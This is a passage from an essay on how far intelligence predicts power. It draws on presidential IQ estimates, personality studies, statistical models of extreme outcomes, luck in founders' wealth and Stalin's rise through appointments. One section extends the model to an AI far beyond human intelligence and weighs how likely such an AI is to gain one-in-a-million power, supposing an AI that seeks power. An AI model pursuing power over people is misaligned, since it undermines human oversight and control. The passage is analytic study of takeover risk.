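Hardly any US presidents left a usable test score, so Dean Keith Simonton (2006), in *Presidential IQ, Openness, Intellectual Brilliance, and Leadership*, estimated IQs for 42 of them. He started from older estimates that psychologists had made from biographies, and filled the gaps statistically using ratings of the presidents' personalities. John Quincy Adams had the highest estimate, while George W. Bush's was near the bottom but still clearly above the population average. Historians tended to give better ratings to presidents with higher estimates.

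IQs inferred from biographies are much less trustworthy than test scores. They depend on whether someone recorded signs of early ability, such as reading Latin at eight, and prominent families left better records of their sons. People who rate a president's intelligence also know what he went on to do, so they may think him brilliant because he succeeded. Historians who rate presidents' performance have read many of the same books as the people who rate their intelligence, so the two sets of ratings can agree even if both are wrong. Since every man rated became president, the estimates can't show how much intelligence helped anyone to win.

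They are at most evidence about the size of a victory. Antonakis and colleagues note that the brightest presidents seem to have performed best in office but won by the narrowest margins. They quote the psychologist Cecil Gibb's old line that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". A few dozen elections with estimated IQs are weak evidence for this. Judge, in the University of Florida release, gives more weight to charisma, because a politician in a democracy has to rally the public behind a programme. His examples are Bill Clinton and Ronald Reagan, who had little in common politically but were both extraverts.

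### Does ruthlessness help?

The most useful evidence on ruthlessness comes from a study that measured people's personalities before their careers began. In *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative) do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*, Cameron Anderson and colleagues (2020) used personality questionnaires that American students had filled in, and found out about 14 years later how much power they had in their organizations. Disagreeable people had risen no higher than others, while extraverts had risen higher.

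Two effects seem to cancel out in the average. Disagreeable people were more aggressive at work, which was associated with having more power, but they were also less generous and cooperative, which was associated with having less. If both effects are real, someone who could be forceful with rivals and generous to allies would do better than someone who was nasty to everyone. The study doesn't establish this, because people who already have power may find it easier to be forceful. It also followed ordinary careers, and a trait that makes no difference to becoming a department head could still matter for becoming a head of state.

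Psychopathy is a more extreme trait, which combines callousness with boldness and poor self-control. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé, 2019) pooled earlier research and found that people with more psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective once they were. A plausible reason is that confidence and charm make a good first impression, and colleagues notice the callousness and poor self-control later. Both links are so weak that psychopathy does little to explain who leads, and they give little support to the popular belief that boardrooms are full of psychopaths.

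*Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency* (Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues, 2012) used personality ratings of 42 presidents by biographers and other experts to separate the bold side of psychopathy from the antisocial side. Presidents who rated high on fearless dominance, a mixture of social confidence and calm under threat, tended to get better marks from historians for leadership, persuasiveness and handling crises. Theodore Roosevelt rated highest. Impulsive and antisocial traits had little connection with overall performance but were associated with some bad outcomes, such as impeachment attempts. The ratings share the weaknesses of the IQ estimates, because the experts knew how each presidency had turned out. Psychologists also dispute whether fearless dominance belongs to psychopathy at all. A person can be bold and calm without being willing to harm anyone, so the study is better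 evidence that courage and charm help a president than that ruthlessness does.

All of these studies come from companies and democracies, where employees can resign or stop cooperating with a leader they dislike, and voters can choose someone else. Leaders there also can't have rivals shot, as Stalin could. Where a leader can kill rivals and followers can't leave, being ungenerous hurts a leader less and aggression helps more, so the two effects that Anderson and colleagues found would probably no longer cancel out. Nobody has given personality tests to hundreds of would-be dictators at the start of their careers, so the evidence for those settings has to come from history.

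## Why the most powerful are seldom the most intelligent

Patel is probably right that the most powerful people are not the best abstract thinkers. But a simple model shows that this would be true even if intelligence helped a great deal in gaining power.

### One million people

Suppose that a person's power depends on intelligence and on everything else, such as social skill, ambition, family and luck:

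*power* = *r* × *intelligence* + √(1 − *r*²) × *everything else*

A simple model treats power as *r* × intelligence + √(1 − *r*²) × everything else. It assumes that intelligence and everything else are unrelated, and that each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Power then also has a standard deviation of 1, and *r* is its correlation with intelligence. If *r* is 0.3, slightly above the correlations that researchers have found between intelligence and income or leadership, everything else has a weight of 0.95, about three times that of intelligence.

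This scale ranks people by power. One person in a million is above +4.75 SD, but that number doesn't measure how many soldiers or dollars the person commands. Real outcomes are far more lopsided than a bell curve. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that the top 0.5% of companies funded by the startup investor Y Combinator account for more than two thirds of the total value.

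In a group of *n* people, the highest value of a trait that follows a bell curve is on average about (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴ SDs above the mean (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*). For a million people, this is 4.87 SDs. If the correlation between intelligence and power is 0.3, the most powerful of them would on average be 0.3 × 4.87 = 1.46 SDs above the mean in intelligence, an IQ of about 122, and 4.65 SDs above the mean in everything else that determines power, taken together. About 72,000 of the million would have a higher IQ than that. The most powerful person would have a 6% chance of being less intelligent than average.

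By the same arithmetic, the most intelligent person would on average be 1.46 standard deviations above the mean in power, or around the top 7%. That is high enough for a good career but far below the level of a ruler. The chance that the same person is both the most intelligent and the most powerful is less than one in a thousand.

Yet intelligence greatly improves the odds of reaching the top. This table gives the chance of passing the one-in-a-million mark for power (+4.75 SD) at different levels of intelligence.

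| IQ | People per million at or above this IQ | Chance of passing the mark | Compared with IQ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500,000 | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 |
| 115 | 159,000 | 1 in 660,000 | 5 times |
| 130 | 23,000 | 1 in 150,000 | 21 times |
| 145 | 1,350 | 1 in 37,000 | 86 times |
| 160 | 32 | 1 in 10,000 | 310 times |

A person with an IQ of 160 (+4 SD) is about 300 times as likely as an average person to pass the mark. But only 32 people in the million are that intelligent, so the most powerful person is one of them about 0.4% of the time.

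### Why the extremes come apart

Gregory Lewis explained this pattern in *Why the tails come apart* (2014), an essay on LessWrong. (The tails are the far ends of a bell curve.) He imagines that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are unrelated. Suppose ten people are 4 standard deviations (SD) above average in intelligence and 500 are 3 SD above. The larger group has many more chances to include someone extraordinarily conscientious. On average, the most conscientious of the 500 is at about +3 SD, compared with about +1.5 SD for the most conscientious of the ten. Adding the two traits gives these people totals of about 6 and 5.5. The richest person will therefore probably come from the less intelligent group, even though a typical member of the other group is richer.

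Lewis also considers whether too much of a good quality might do harm, as in the theory that leaders can be too clever for their followers. He thinks such trade-offs are common, but he doubts that each case has its own hidden one, because for almost any two related traits, those who rank highest on one are not those who rank highest on the other. The fastest servers in tennis, for example, are not the best players. In his toy example, the richest person isn't the most intelligent even though there is no such trade-off.

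Even if intelligence and power were very strongly correlated, the most powerful person might still not be the most intelligent. The pseudonymous writer Gwern ran simulations for *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* to find how strongly two traits must correlate for the same person to rank first in both half the time. The correlation must be 0.78 among ten people and 0.91 among 100. No social science correlation between a test score and a career comes close to that. Gwern therefore warns against concluding that one trait doesn't matter to another just because different people rank first in each.

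### Comparing successful people with each other

Looking only at powerful people understates how much intelligence matters for gaining power. In the model, the correlation between intelligence and power falls from 0.3 in the whole population to about 0.1 among the top 1% for power, because people in that group differ much less in power. Intelligence is unrelated to the other factors that contribute to power in the population, but within the top 1% the correlation between them is about −0.64, because anyone who got there without much intelligence must have had a lot of something else.

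Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after the Mayo Clinic physician and statistician who identified it in the 1940s (*Taming Entanglement*, 2025). *How causal perspectives can inform neuroscience data analysis* (2025) illustrates it with football. Even if attacking and defending skills are unrelated in the population, they will seem to conflict among professionals, because a player who is poor at one has to be very good at the other to get a contract.

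The paradox is at the centre of a recent dispute about prodigies. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on science, music, chess and sport, and concluded that among the very best adults, those who reached the highest peaks had tended to perform less well when young. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) asks whether this is just an effect of selection, and notes that short players do pretty well in the NBA, the American basketball league. A short man has to be exceptionally skilled to get into the NBA. The Danish blog Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes a similar criticism by Michel Nivard, who argues that early and adult performance are positively correlated in the population and that looking only at the elite reverses the relationship.

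In the two-factor model, however, selecting people by their power alone can weaken the correlation between intelligence and power but can't make it negative. For that, something else must be involved, such as a separate effect of intelligence on who gets into the group. If a political party admitted people who were either clever or well connected, and then promoted the well connected, its clever members would tend to have fewer connections and so less power. Someone who studied only party members would conclude that intelligence held people back, even though it had helped many of them get into the party.

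### Able people who don't seek power

The model covers everyone, including people who never wanted power. A commenter on Lewis's essay suggests that many of the people with the highest IQs go into mathematics, science and technology rather than into business to make money. If so, the correlation across the whole population understates how much intelligence helps people who seek power.

If people with an IQ of 160 are half as likely to seek great power as people with an IQ of 100, but end up with it 300 times as often, then those who seek it must succeed 600 times as often as seekers with an IQ of 100. If they are twice as likely to seek it, the advantage among seekers is only 150 times. The figure for seekers is more relevant to an AI that is trying to gain power, but it is harder to measure. Even the losing candidates in Sweden scored above average, so we can't assume that able people generally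 stay out of politics, though party selection may explain some of this.

### When one strength can't make up for a weakness

The model adds intelligence to everything else, so a large enough surplus of one makes up for any shortage of the other. Power may instead require being above +2 SD in each of four unrelated things, such as intelligence, social skill, ambition and the right connections. About 2.3% of people meet each requirement, so one person in 3.7 million meets all four. Someone who is certain to meet the intelligence requirement has a one in 85,000 chance of meeting the other three, which is 44 times a random person's chance of meeting all four. In this version, people below +2 SD in intelligence never get power, but those above it have the same chance at +3 SD as at +10.

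This reasoning depends on the components following a bell curve as much as on their being added together. Some things, perhaps including luck, have fat tails, which means that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. Cunningham (2024), in *Too Much Good News is Bad News*, shows that when an outcome is the sum of several components, an extreme outcome suggests that every component was unusually high if all have thin tails, but that just one was, and the others were ordinary, if they have fat tails. When only one of two components has a fat tail, the expected value of the other first rises as outcomes improve and then falls. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) likewise found that the average skill of those who survive a selection process can rise at first and later fall. So a dip in ability at the very top, like the slight one among Swedish earners, need not mean that high ability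 is a handicap.

The 300-fold advantage would also nearly disappear if everything other than intelligence followed a fat-tailed curve. With a common one (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom), a person at +4 SD in intelligence would be only about 7% more likely than an average person to pass the one-in-a-million mark, because almost everyone above it would have got there through a single stroke of extreme luck.

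Data on Swedish chief executives suggest that the bell-curve version is nearer the truth for top jobs in large companies. About 150 of 1.3 million men ran large companies, and their median cognitive score was 0.95 SDs above average. If these were the 150 most powerful men in the group, *r* would have to be about 0.24 for the bell-curve model to match that score. The model then predicts that men in the top 4% for cognitive ability would be about ten times as likely to run a large company as men in the bottom three quarters, which they were. With the same *r*, the fat-tailed version predicts that they would be only about 1.2 times as likely. The bell curve might do much worse for the very largest fortunes.

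### Extending the line beyond human intelligence

In the original model, someone with only average luck, connections and so on would need an IQ of nearly 340 to expect one-in-a-million power. That is about 16 SD above the mean, the point at which 0.3 × *intelligence* reaches the required 4.75.

It is hard to say what an IQ of +16 SD would mean, because IQ is a scale of ranks and +16 SD is a rank of one in about 10⁵⁷. Gwern puts the number of people who have ever lived at about 120 billion, so the most intelligent of them would be below +7 SD. Bostrom made a similar point with an imaginary AI that has an IQ of 6,455. A 2020 blog summary of *Superintelligence* explains that nobody could tell from this number what the AI could do, and that it might be superhuman at test questions and not much else.

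Human data also don't settle whether each extra SD of intelligence keeps adding the same amount of power. This table compares the straight line with two invented curves. The flattening curve is 2 tanh(0.15*x*) and the steepening one is 0.3*x* + 0.003*x*³, where *x* is intelligence in SDs.

| Intelligence | Expected power: straight line | Flattening curve | Steepening curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 SD | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
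| +2 SD | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| +3 SD | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| +16 SD | 4.8 | 2.0 | 17 |

Up to +3 SD, the three curves are almost the same. To tell the flattening curve from the line, researchers would need to know how much power well over a thousand people at +3 SD had, but the Swedish army's test groups everyone in the top 4% together. At +16 SD, one curve predicts a fairly successful person and the other predicts power far beyond anything in human history.

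There are reasons to expect either shape. Grace discusses how much "headroom" there is for improving on human performance. Nobody can beat a careful human at tic-tac-toe, and chaos may keep even a very intelligent system from predicting the weather much further ahead than people can. If politics is like the weather in this respect, the curve flattens. But success in a contest depends on being better than the opponent, so further improvement can continue to help for as long as the opponent keeps competing. The curve could also steepen if a more capable mind could gain power in ways no human can, such as by inventing a decisive weapon alone.

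The weak correlation among humans therefore doesn't show that a vastly more intelligent AI would be weak, but it gives little support to predictions of an AI takeover either. On the straight line, a mind at +7 SD, slightly beyond the most intelligent human ever, would have only about one chance in 370 of passing the one-in-a-million mark. This estimate also assumes that its other traits are a random draw from the human population, which need not be true of an AI.

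## Skill, luck and early advantage among founders and billionaires

A model that adds up a person's advantages works fairly well for top jobs but less well for fortunes, because each gain in wealth builds on earlier ones. A founder has to start a company and keep it alive through its first years. Early success then attracts investors and good staff, and the company can reinvest its profits to earn more. Small differences in luck or skill can therefore turn into enormous differences in wealth.

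### Ten tosses of a coin

Suppose 1,024 people each start with the same sum and toss a fair coin ten times, and each toss doubles or halves their money. On average, one of them would win every toss and end with 1,024 times the starting sum, and ten would win nine tosses and end with 256 times. These eleven people, about 1% of the group, would have 38% of all the money, even though nobody has any skill. The median person would end with the sum they started with.

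Now suppose skill raises some people's chance of winning each toss from 50% to 60%. A skilled person's chance of winning all ten is about 1 in 165, about six times an unskilled person's. If a tenth of the group had this skill, they would make up about 41% of those who won every toss. Skilled people would be heavily overrepresented among these winners, but most of the winners would still be unskilled.

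Founders also have to survive long enough to get rich, and in this example rich parents protect them from early failure better than skill does. If people have to quit once they are down to a quarter of their starting money, 55% of the unskilled and 34% of the skilled are out within ten tosses. Among unskilled people whose families keep them going until they are down to a sixteenth, only 23% are out in that time.

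Luck can also make surviving companies look as if they have learned from their mistakes. Companies' failure rates first rise with age and then fall, and the usual explanation is that the survivors have learned. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a model that produces the same pattern by chance alone. In the model, companies with early bad luck close, and those with early good luck build up reserves that keep them going later.

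In the coin game, winning one toss doesn't change the odds of the next. In business it may, because early success, whether earned or lucky, can make later success more likely. This is called cumulative advantage. Suppose everyone's first toss is fair, but investors then back the winners and raise their chance to 60% on each of the other nine. An unskilled person would be about five times as likely to win all ten as in the original game, almost the same increase as real skill would give. It would be hard to tell skill from early advantage by looking at track records, so researchers have run experiments in which they assign early success at random.

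### Experiments with random early success

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs, and their choices served as a measure of each song's quality. The others also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds" with separate download counts, so they could compare how the same songs did in each.

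Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects were stronger when the site listed songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Denrell and Liu note in *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip* that a song of medium quality came first in one world after happening to be popular early.

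Salganik and Watts later reversed the popularity rankings and showed the false figures to new visitors. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, they report that for most songs the false popularity became real over time, but that the very best songs eventually recovered.

The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues tested the idea on four real websites. They picked 200 new, unfunded projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and donated to 100 of them, chosen at random (Healy, *Success breeds success up to a point*, 2014). They gave other kinds of help to product reviewers, Wikipedia editors and people running petitions. The figures in the table come from a university press release, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014).

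| Website | Random help | Later success | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | A donation | A donation from someone else | 39% | 70% |
| Epinions | A "very helpful" rating | A "very helpful" rating from users | 77% | 90% |
| Wikipedia | An award | Another award within five months | 31% | 40% |
| Change.org | 12 signatures | At least one more signature | 52% | 66% |

More help did not bring proportionally more success. In a second Kickstarter experiment, 32% of projects without help attracted a donation, compared with 74% of those that got one donation from the researchers and 87% of those that got four. The difference between 74% and 87% could have been due to chance. Van de Rijt's team concluded that cumulative advantage alone may not produce the extreme inequality often blamed on it.

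The petitions are the closest of these cases to politics, but the evidence from them is weaker. The first experiment found no significant effect on how fast petitions gained signatures, so van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues ran a larger one with 400 petitions. *Success breeds success in collective political behavior* reports that signatures attracted more signatures, but the effect was small.

Early success can also change how people behave. In a laboratory contest in *How success breeds success* (2022), people who won the first round by chance were about 20 percentage points more likely to win the second, partly because they then worked longer and more productively. *Selecting the Best* (Drugov, Meyer and Möller, 2026) shows mathematically that even an organization with the best possible procedure for finding the abler of two people will favour whoever does well early, so the advantage from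 early luck lasts.

### Who starts companies, and who succeeds again

Most self-employed people are nothing like billionaires. Incorporation is most useful to someone planning a large or risky investment, so *Smart and Illicit* (Levine and Rubinstein, 2016) separates owners of incorporated businesses from other self-employed people. It uses the same long-running American survey in which Zagorsky found almost no link between test scores and wealth.

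People who went on to own incorporated businesses had scored higher on tests when young than people who became employees, and came from richer and better-educated families. They had also broken more rules. They scored 0.2 SD higher than future employees on an index of survey answers about such things as shoplifting, assault, drug dealing and trouble with the police, and were twice as likely to say they had taken something by force. Young people who combined high test scores with rule-breaking were especially likely to own such a business later, and their earnings rose the most when they did.

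This finding makes ruthlessness look more useful to owners than to employees, among whom disagreeable people had risen no higher than others. Part of the reason may be that owners don't need a boss's approval to get ahead. But 0.2 SD is a small difference, and it depends on what young people were willing to admit. The median incorporated business in the survey had only two employees, so the study is mostly about comfortable business owners rather than tycoons.

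The most successful founders are also older than people tend to imagine. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) used official American records and found that the founders of the fastest-growing one in 1,000 new companies were on average 45 when they started. Founders who had worked in the same industry were much more likely to succeed. People usually reason fastest in their twenties, so if founders mainly needed mental speed, we would expect the most successful ones to be younger. Older founders have had more time to learn a trade, save money and meet useful people, and the averages don't show which of these helps most.

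Founders who start more than one company provide a better test of skill. *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) studied American companies funded by venture capital firms, which invest in young businesses. It counted a founder as successful if the company sold shares to the public or filed to do so. Founders who had succeeded before had a 30% chance of succeeding again, compared with 21% for first-time founders and 22% for those who had failed before.

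These figures leave plenty of room for luck, since 70% of previously successful founders failed to repeat their success. They are also compatible with large differences in skill, because one earlier success or failure is a very noisy measure of skill. If lasting differences between founders caused the whole gap between 30% and 22%, the founders' true chances of success would have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. A founder one standard deviation above the average would have about a 36% chance of success, and a founder one standard deviation below it would have about a 12% chance.

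Part of the gap seems to come from choosing when and where to start. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. Choosing well seems to be partly a skill, because founders who had picked a good industry and year once tended to do so again. Their next companies also tended to beat others in the same industry. But founders who had beaten their competitors the first time were no better at picking a good industry and year later.

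Gompers and colleagues think that the founders with good timing could more easily get money, engineers and customers for their next company because of their record, even if they were not better managers. If so, cumulative advantage magnifies a real difference in skill. This account fits their finding that backing from a top venture capital firm improved the chances of first-time founders and of those who had failed, but made no difference to founders who had already succeeded. Those founders may already have had what a top firm could offer, or may have been good enough not to need it.

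### Inheritance and investment returns

Norway and Sweden have taxed wealth and kept detailed records of what households own, so researchers there can follow fortunes as they grow. *Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy?* (Ozkan et al., 2023) compares the richest 0.1% of Norwegian households at age 50 with those in the middle. Inheritance explained about a third of the wealth gap. Higher saving and investment returns explained most of the rest, and higher pay explained very little. About a quarter of the richest started out owing more than they owned.

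Hardly any of the wealth gap between the middle and the very top comes from pay, which helps explain why test scores predict income better than they predict wealth.

Higher returns could be a sign of skill. Andreas Fagereng and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, found that richer Norwegians earn higher returns, that returns differ even among people who own the same type of asset, and that these differences persist from year to year. They attribute this partly to financial knowledge and talent for business. In Sweden, however, Laurent Bach, Laurent Calvet and Paolo Sodini (2020) found in *Rich Pickings?* that the rich earn higher returns mainly because they take more risk. A family with a large fortune can survive losses that would ruin most people, so the returns to risk are partly a result of already being rich.

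### Are the biggest winners the most skilled?

In the coin game, people who win more tosses are always more likely to be skilled. Denrell and Liu showed in 2012 that this may not be true when success makes further success more likely, and does so more strongly in some settings than in others. Denrell explains on his website that an extreme result then indicates strong rich-get-richer effects rather than exceptional skill.

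Suppose that 1,000 founders enter a steady industry and 1,000 enter a runaway one, where early luck decides almost everything. A tenth of each group is highly skilled. In the steady industry, 60 founders, 50 of them highly skilled, make $10 million each, and nobody makes more. In the runaway industry, ten founders, two of them highly skilled, become billionaires, and the rest get nothing. So 83% of the founders with $10 million are highly skilled, compared with only 20% of the billionaires. Even so, a billionaire is twice as likely to be highly skilled as the average founder.

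Liu and Tsay report a similar pattern in music. Among 8,297 acts in the American charts between 1980 and 2008, those that reached the top 20 did worse with their next single than those that peaked between 22nd and 30th.

The pattern also depends on what people know about the industry. If everyone knows that success feeds on itself strongly there, a big win is no longer evidence of how strongly it does. Denrell and Liu's later paper finds a dip among middling successes instead. Average audience ratings of action and adventure films rise with sales, then fall, then rise again among the biggest hits. A film with middling sales may have disappointed audiences despite a big launch, while the biggest hits have usually had both a big launch and some quality.

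Risk-taking can also mean that the top performers aren't the most skilled. Suppose cautious founders do half a standard deviation (SD) better than reckless ones on average, but reckless founders' results are spread one and a half times as widely. If both follow bell curves, a reckless founder is over 100 times as likely as a cautious one to end up more than five SDs above the reckless average. With enough competitors, the winner will almost certainly be someone who took wild risks, and many others who took the same risks will have gone bankrupt.

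Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda argue in *Talent vs Luck* (2018) that the most talented people almost never become the most successful. They note that talent follows a bell curve while wealth is far more lopsided, and suggest that randomness explains the difference. But wealth can be lopsided without any luck if talent multiplies it. If each extra standard deviation of talent made people ten times richer, someone four standard deviations above average would have 10,000 times as much as a person of average talent.

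Their evidence is a simulation in which people with equal starting capital run into good and bad luck over a working life. Bad luck halves a person's capital regardless of talent. Good luck doubles it, but only if the person exploits the opportunity, which happens 60% of the time for a person of average talent and 70% for a person one standard deviation above. Talent never helps people find opportunities or avoid disasters. Under these rules, it is not surprising that the richest person is usually someone of fairly ordinary talent who had a lot of good luck.

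The simulation shows that this could happen in a world where talent matters somewhat, but not how much luck matters in the real world, because its creators chose the rules and numbers instead of estimating them from people's careers. One of the rules also looks wrong for founders, since Gompers and colleagues found that some founders repeatedly start companies at good times.

### When wealth becomes political power

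A rich person has power over employees and suppliers, but turning money into control of a government is harder. Silvio Berlusconi managed it in Italy. He made a fortune in property and then built three national television channels. When judges ordered his channels off the air in parts of the country in 1984, his political ally Bettino Craxi, the prime minister, issued a decree that let them resume broadcasting. Corruption scandals destroyed Craxi's party and the other main governing parties in the early 1990s. Berlusconi founded his own party, using staff from his advertising company to organize it, and within months won the 1994 election and became prime minister.

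Silvio Berlusconi's television channels seem to have won him votes, though not many. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compared towns that received the channels early with similar towns that got them later. Support for his party in 1994 was about one percentage point higher in the early towns. The collapse of his rivals probably helped him much more. Without such an opening, money can achieve very little. Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion on his campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination and won only American Samoa.

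A state can also take away wealth more easily than skill, because wealth depends on officials and courts recognizing who owns what. Mikhail Khodorkovsky got control of the oil company Yukos cheaply when the Russian government sold state property in the 1990s, and by 2003 he was the richest man in Russia. He funded opposition parties and publicly challenged President Vladimir Putin over corruption. Police arrested him that October, and the tax authorities billed Yukos for billions of dollars. In December 2004 the state auctioned Yukos's main oil-producing unit to an unknown bidder, and the state oil company Rosneft bought that bidder within days. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison. He could fund political parties, but the police, prosecutors and tax officials owed their jobs to Putin's government.

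## How Stalin and other dictators rose through control of appointments

Joseph Stalin came to rule the Soviet Union largely by deciding who got official jobs. He had no fortune at the time, and few people outside the Communist Party knew his name.

### The General Secretary

In April 1922 the Central Committee, which ran the party between congresses, made Stalin its General Secretary. The party had created the post to tidy up administration, manage personnel and enforce decisions, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary*, and Stalin had a reputation as a tough and efficient organizer. The Secretariat, which he now headed, did not rank especially high at the time, as Siegelbaum points out in *Lenin's Succession*. The Politburo made the party's most important decisions. Its seven members included Vladimir Lenin, the country's leader, Leon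 Trotsky, who had built the Red Army, and Stalin himself, who could therefore help to make a decision and then choose the people who carried it out.

One of his departments kept files on party officials and assigned them to posts. It made about 10,000 postings in his first year. The most valuable were those of the provincial party secretaries, because of a chain that led back to Stalin himself:

1. The Secretariat chose or approved the provincial secretaries.
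2. The provincial secretaries largely decided which delegates their province sent to the party congress.
3. The congress elected the Central Committee.
4. The Central Committee elected the Politburo and the General Secretary.

The people who could dismiss Stalin therefore owed their seats, through one or two intermediate steps, to people he had appointed. The Central Committee also grew from 27 full members in 1922 to 71 in 1927, which let him add supporters before he had to remove opponents.

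Historians sometimes call this chain a "circular flow of power". Harris (2009), in *Stalin as General Secretary*, warns that evidence from the Soviet archives contradicts one part of the usual account, that Stalin could count on his appointees' personal loyalty. Nikolai Uglanov, for example, became head of the Moscow party in 1924 and backed Stalin against one set of rivals in 1925, but three years later he sided with the next set and lost his job. The chain could still work without loyalty, because a provincial secretary who wanted to keep his post had reason to vote for the man who could remove him.

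### One rival at a time

Stalin never fought all his rivals at once. In each round, he had allies who thought somebody else was the greater danger.

| Years | Stalin's main allies | Their opponents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1923–25 | Zinoviev and Kamenev | Trotsky | Trotsky lost control of the army in January 1925 |
| 1925–27 | Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky | Zinoviev and Kamenev, later joined by Trotsky | The party expelled all three in late 1927 |
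| 1928–29 | Molotov, Voroshilov and others he had promoted | Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky | Bukharin lost his Politburo seat in November 1929 |

Stalin's defeat of Grigory Zinoviev shows how much appointments mattered. Zinoviev ran the Leningrad party and had filled it with his own people, the same method Stalin used, but only in one city. When he and Lev Kamenev challenged Stalin at the congress of December 1925, they lost by 559 votes to 65, and nearly all their support came from the Leningrad delegation. If delegates had been weighing the arguments, Zinoviev would surely have persuaded more of those from other provinces. Within weeks Stalin's allies went to Leningrad and replaced Zinoviev's officials.

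Trotsky was far more famous than Stalin and a much better speaker and writer. But he had joined the Bolsheviks, as the Communists then called themselves, only in 1917, and many older members found him arrogant. He was also often ill, and missed Lenin's funeral in January 1924. According to the historian Stephen Kotkin's biography of Stalin, reviewed in *The Leader and the System* (David-Fox 2016), Trotsky tried to build a base through a "dictatorship of industry" that would outweigh Stalin's hold on the party apparatus. That would have meant ending the New Economic Policy, which allowed private trade and which most of the leadership still supported. Trotsky's fame also hurt him, because it made Zinoviev and Kamenev prefer to ally with Stalin.

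### Lenin's warning

Lenin had a stroke the month after Stalin's appointment. In notes he dictated that December, he worried that Stalin had gathered enormous power and might not use it carefully. *Making the Stalinist Revolution* recounts that Lenin criticized all the other contenders too. In a postscript of 4 January 1923, Lenin called Stalin "too rude" and suggested that someone else might make a better General Secretary.

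By the time senior officials discussed the notes in May 1924, Lenin was dead. He had named no successor, and any rival who quoted him against Stalin could expect to hear what Lenin had written about that rival. Zinoviev and Kamenev argued for keeping Stalin because they needed him against Trotsky. The leadership arranged for each provincial delegation to hear the notes separately, so the full congress never debated them. Stalin then offered to resign, and the Central Committee told him to stay. (He later claimed that even Trotsky had voted for this.)

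Kotkin suspects that Lenin's wife and secretaries concocted parts of the notes. Khlevniuk is certain that Lenin, in his last active weeks, moved against Stalin, but thinks he was only rebalancing power among his subordinates and probably didn't mean to remove Stalin from the leadership. David-Fox leans toward Khlevniuk, because it would be odd if no leading Bolshevik had contested a forgery in the 1920s. Whoever wrote the notes, the people who could have acted on them had more immediate reasons to keep Stalin.

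### What Stalin was good at

Kotkin and Khlevniuk both reject the old view that Stalin was a mediocrity. Kotkin rates his intelligence and willpower very highly in Open's *Stalin was a man of surpassing intelligence and willpower*. Khlevniuk is less impressed by Stalin's mind and notes that he habitually reduced complicated problems to slogans. But neither has to assume that Stalin was the best theorist or speaker in the Politburo to explain his rise. Like the Swedish chief executives, he seems to have been able enough for the job without being the cleverest man available.

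Intelligence tests hardly measure Stalin's more unusual strengths. He had an excellent memory for people and their past quarrels, and he was willing to do paperwork that his colleagues found tedious. He was also patient. When Zinoviev's supporters wanted to expel Trotsky from the party in early 1925, Stalin opposed them, which made him look like the moderate.

Being underestimated also helped Stalin. *Revolution and Politics in Russia* says he "accumulated great power before he acquired fame", and cites Nikita Khrushchev, a later Soviet leader, who told a party congress in 1956 that 99% of those present had known very little about Stalin before 1924. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many of those delegates would have been children in 1924, and Khrushchev was attacking Stalin's reputation. Zinoviev and Kamenev are better evidence, because they knew Stalin well and still thought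 Trotsky was the one to fear.

Stalin's readiness to kill explains less of his rise than his later record might suggest. He had ordered executions during the civil war, but in the 1920s he beat his chief rivals with votes, transfers and expulsions. He had been dictator for years before he had Zinoviev and Kamenev shot in 1936, Bukharin shot in 1938 and Trotsky murdered by an agent in 1940. Kotkin remarks in The American Interest's *Stalin* (2017) that Stalin later broke the men who had helped him rise. By Khrushchev's count, Stalin's police arrested and shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934.

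These abilities would not have produced a dictatorship in an ordinary political party. The Bolsheviks had already outlawed their competitors and set up a secret police before Stalin became General Secretary. In 1921 they had banned factions within the party, so anyone who gathered votes against the leadership risked expulsion. An official in a democratic party can pack committees too, but the losers can leave and start another party. Kotkin told Princeton Alumni Weekly that the First World War had to destroy the whole world order before Stalin could get anywhere near power. He also counts the timing of Lenin's stroke as luck, but credits Stalin with "uncommon skill" in building his dictatorship.

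The office alone was not enough to gain power either. Two men held a similar post just before Stalin. Nikolai Krestinsky lost it in 1921 after siding with Trotsky in a dispute about trade unions, and his successor, Vyacheslav Molotov, became Stalin's deputy.

### The same office after Stalin

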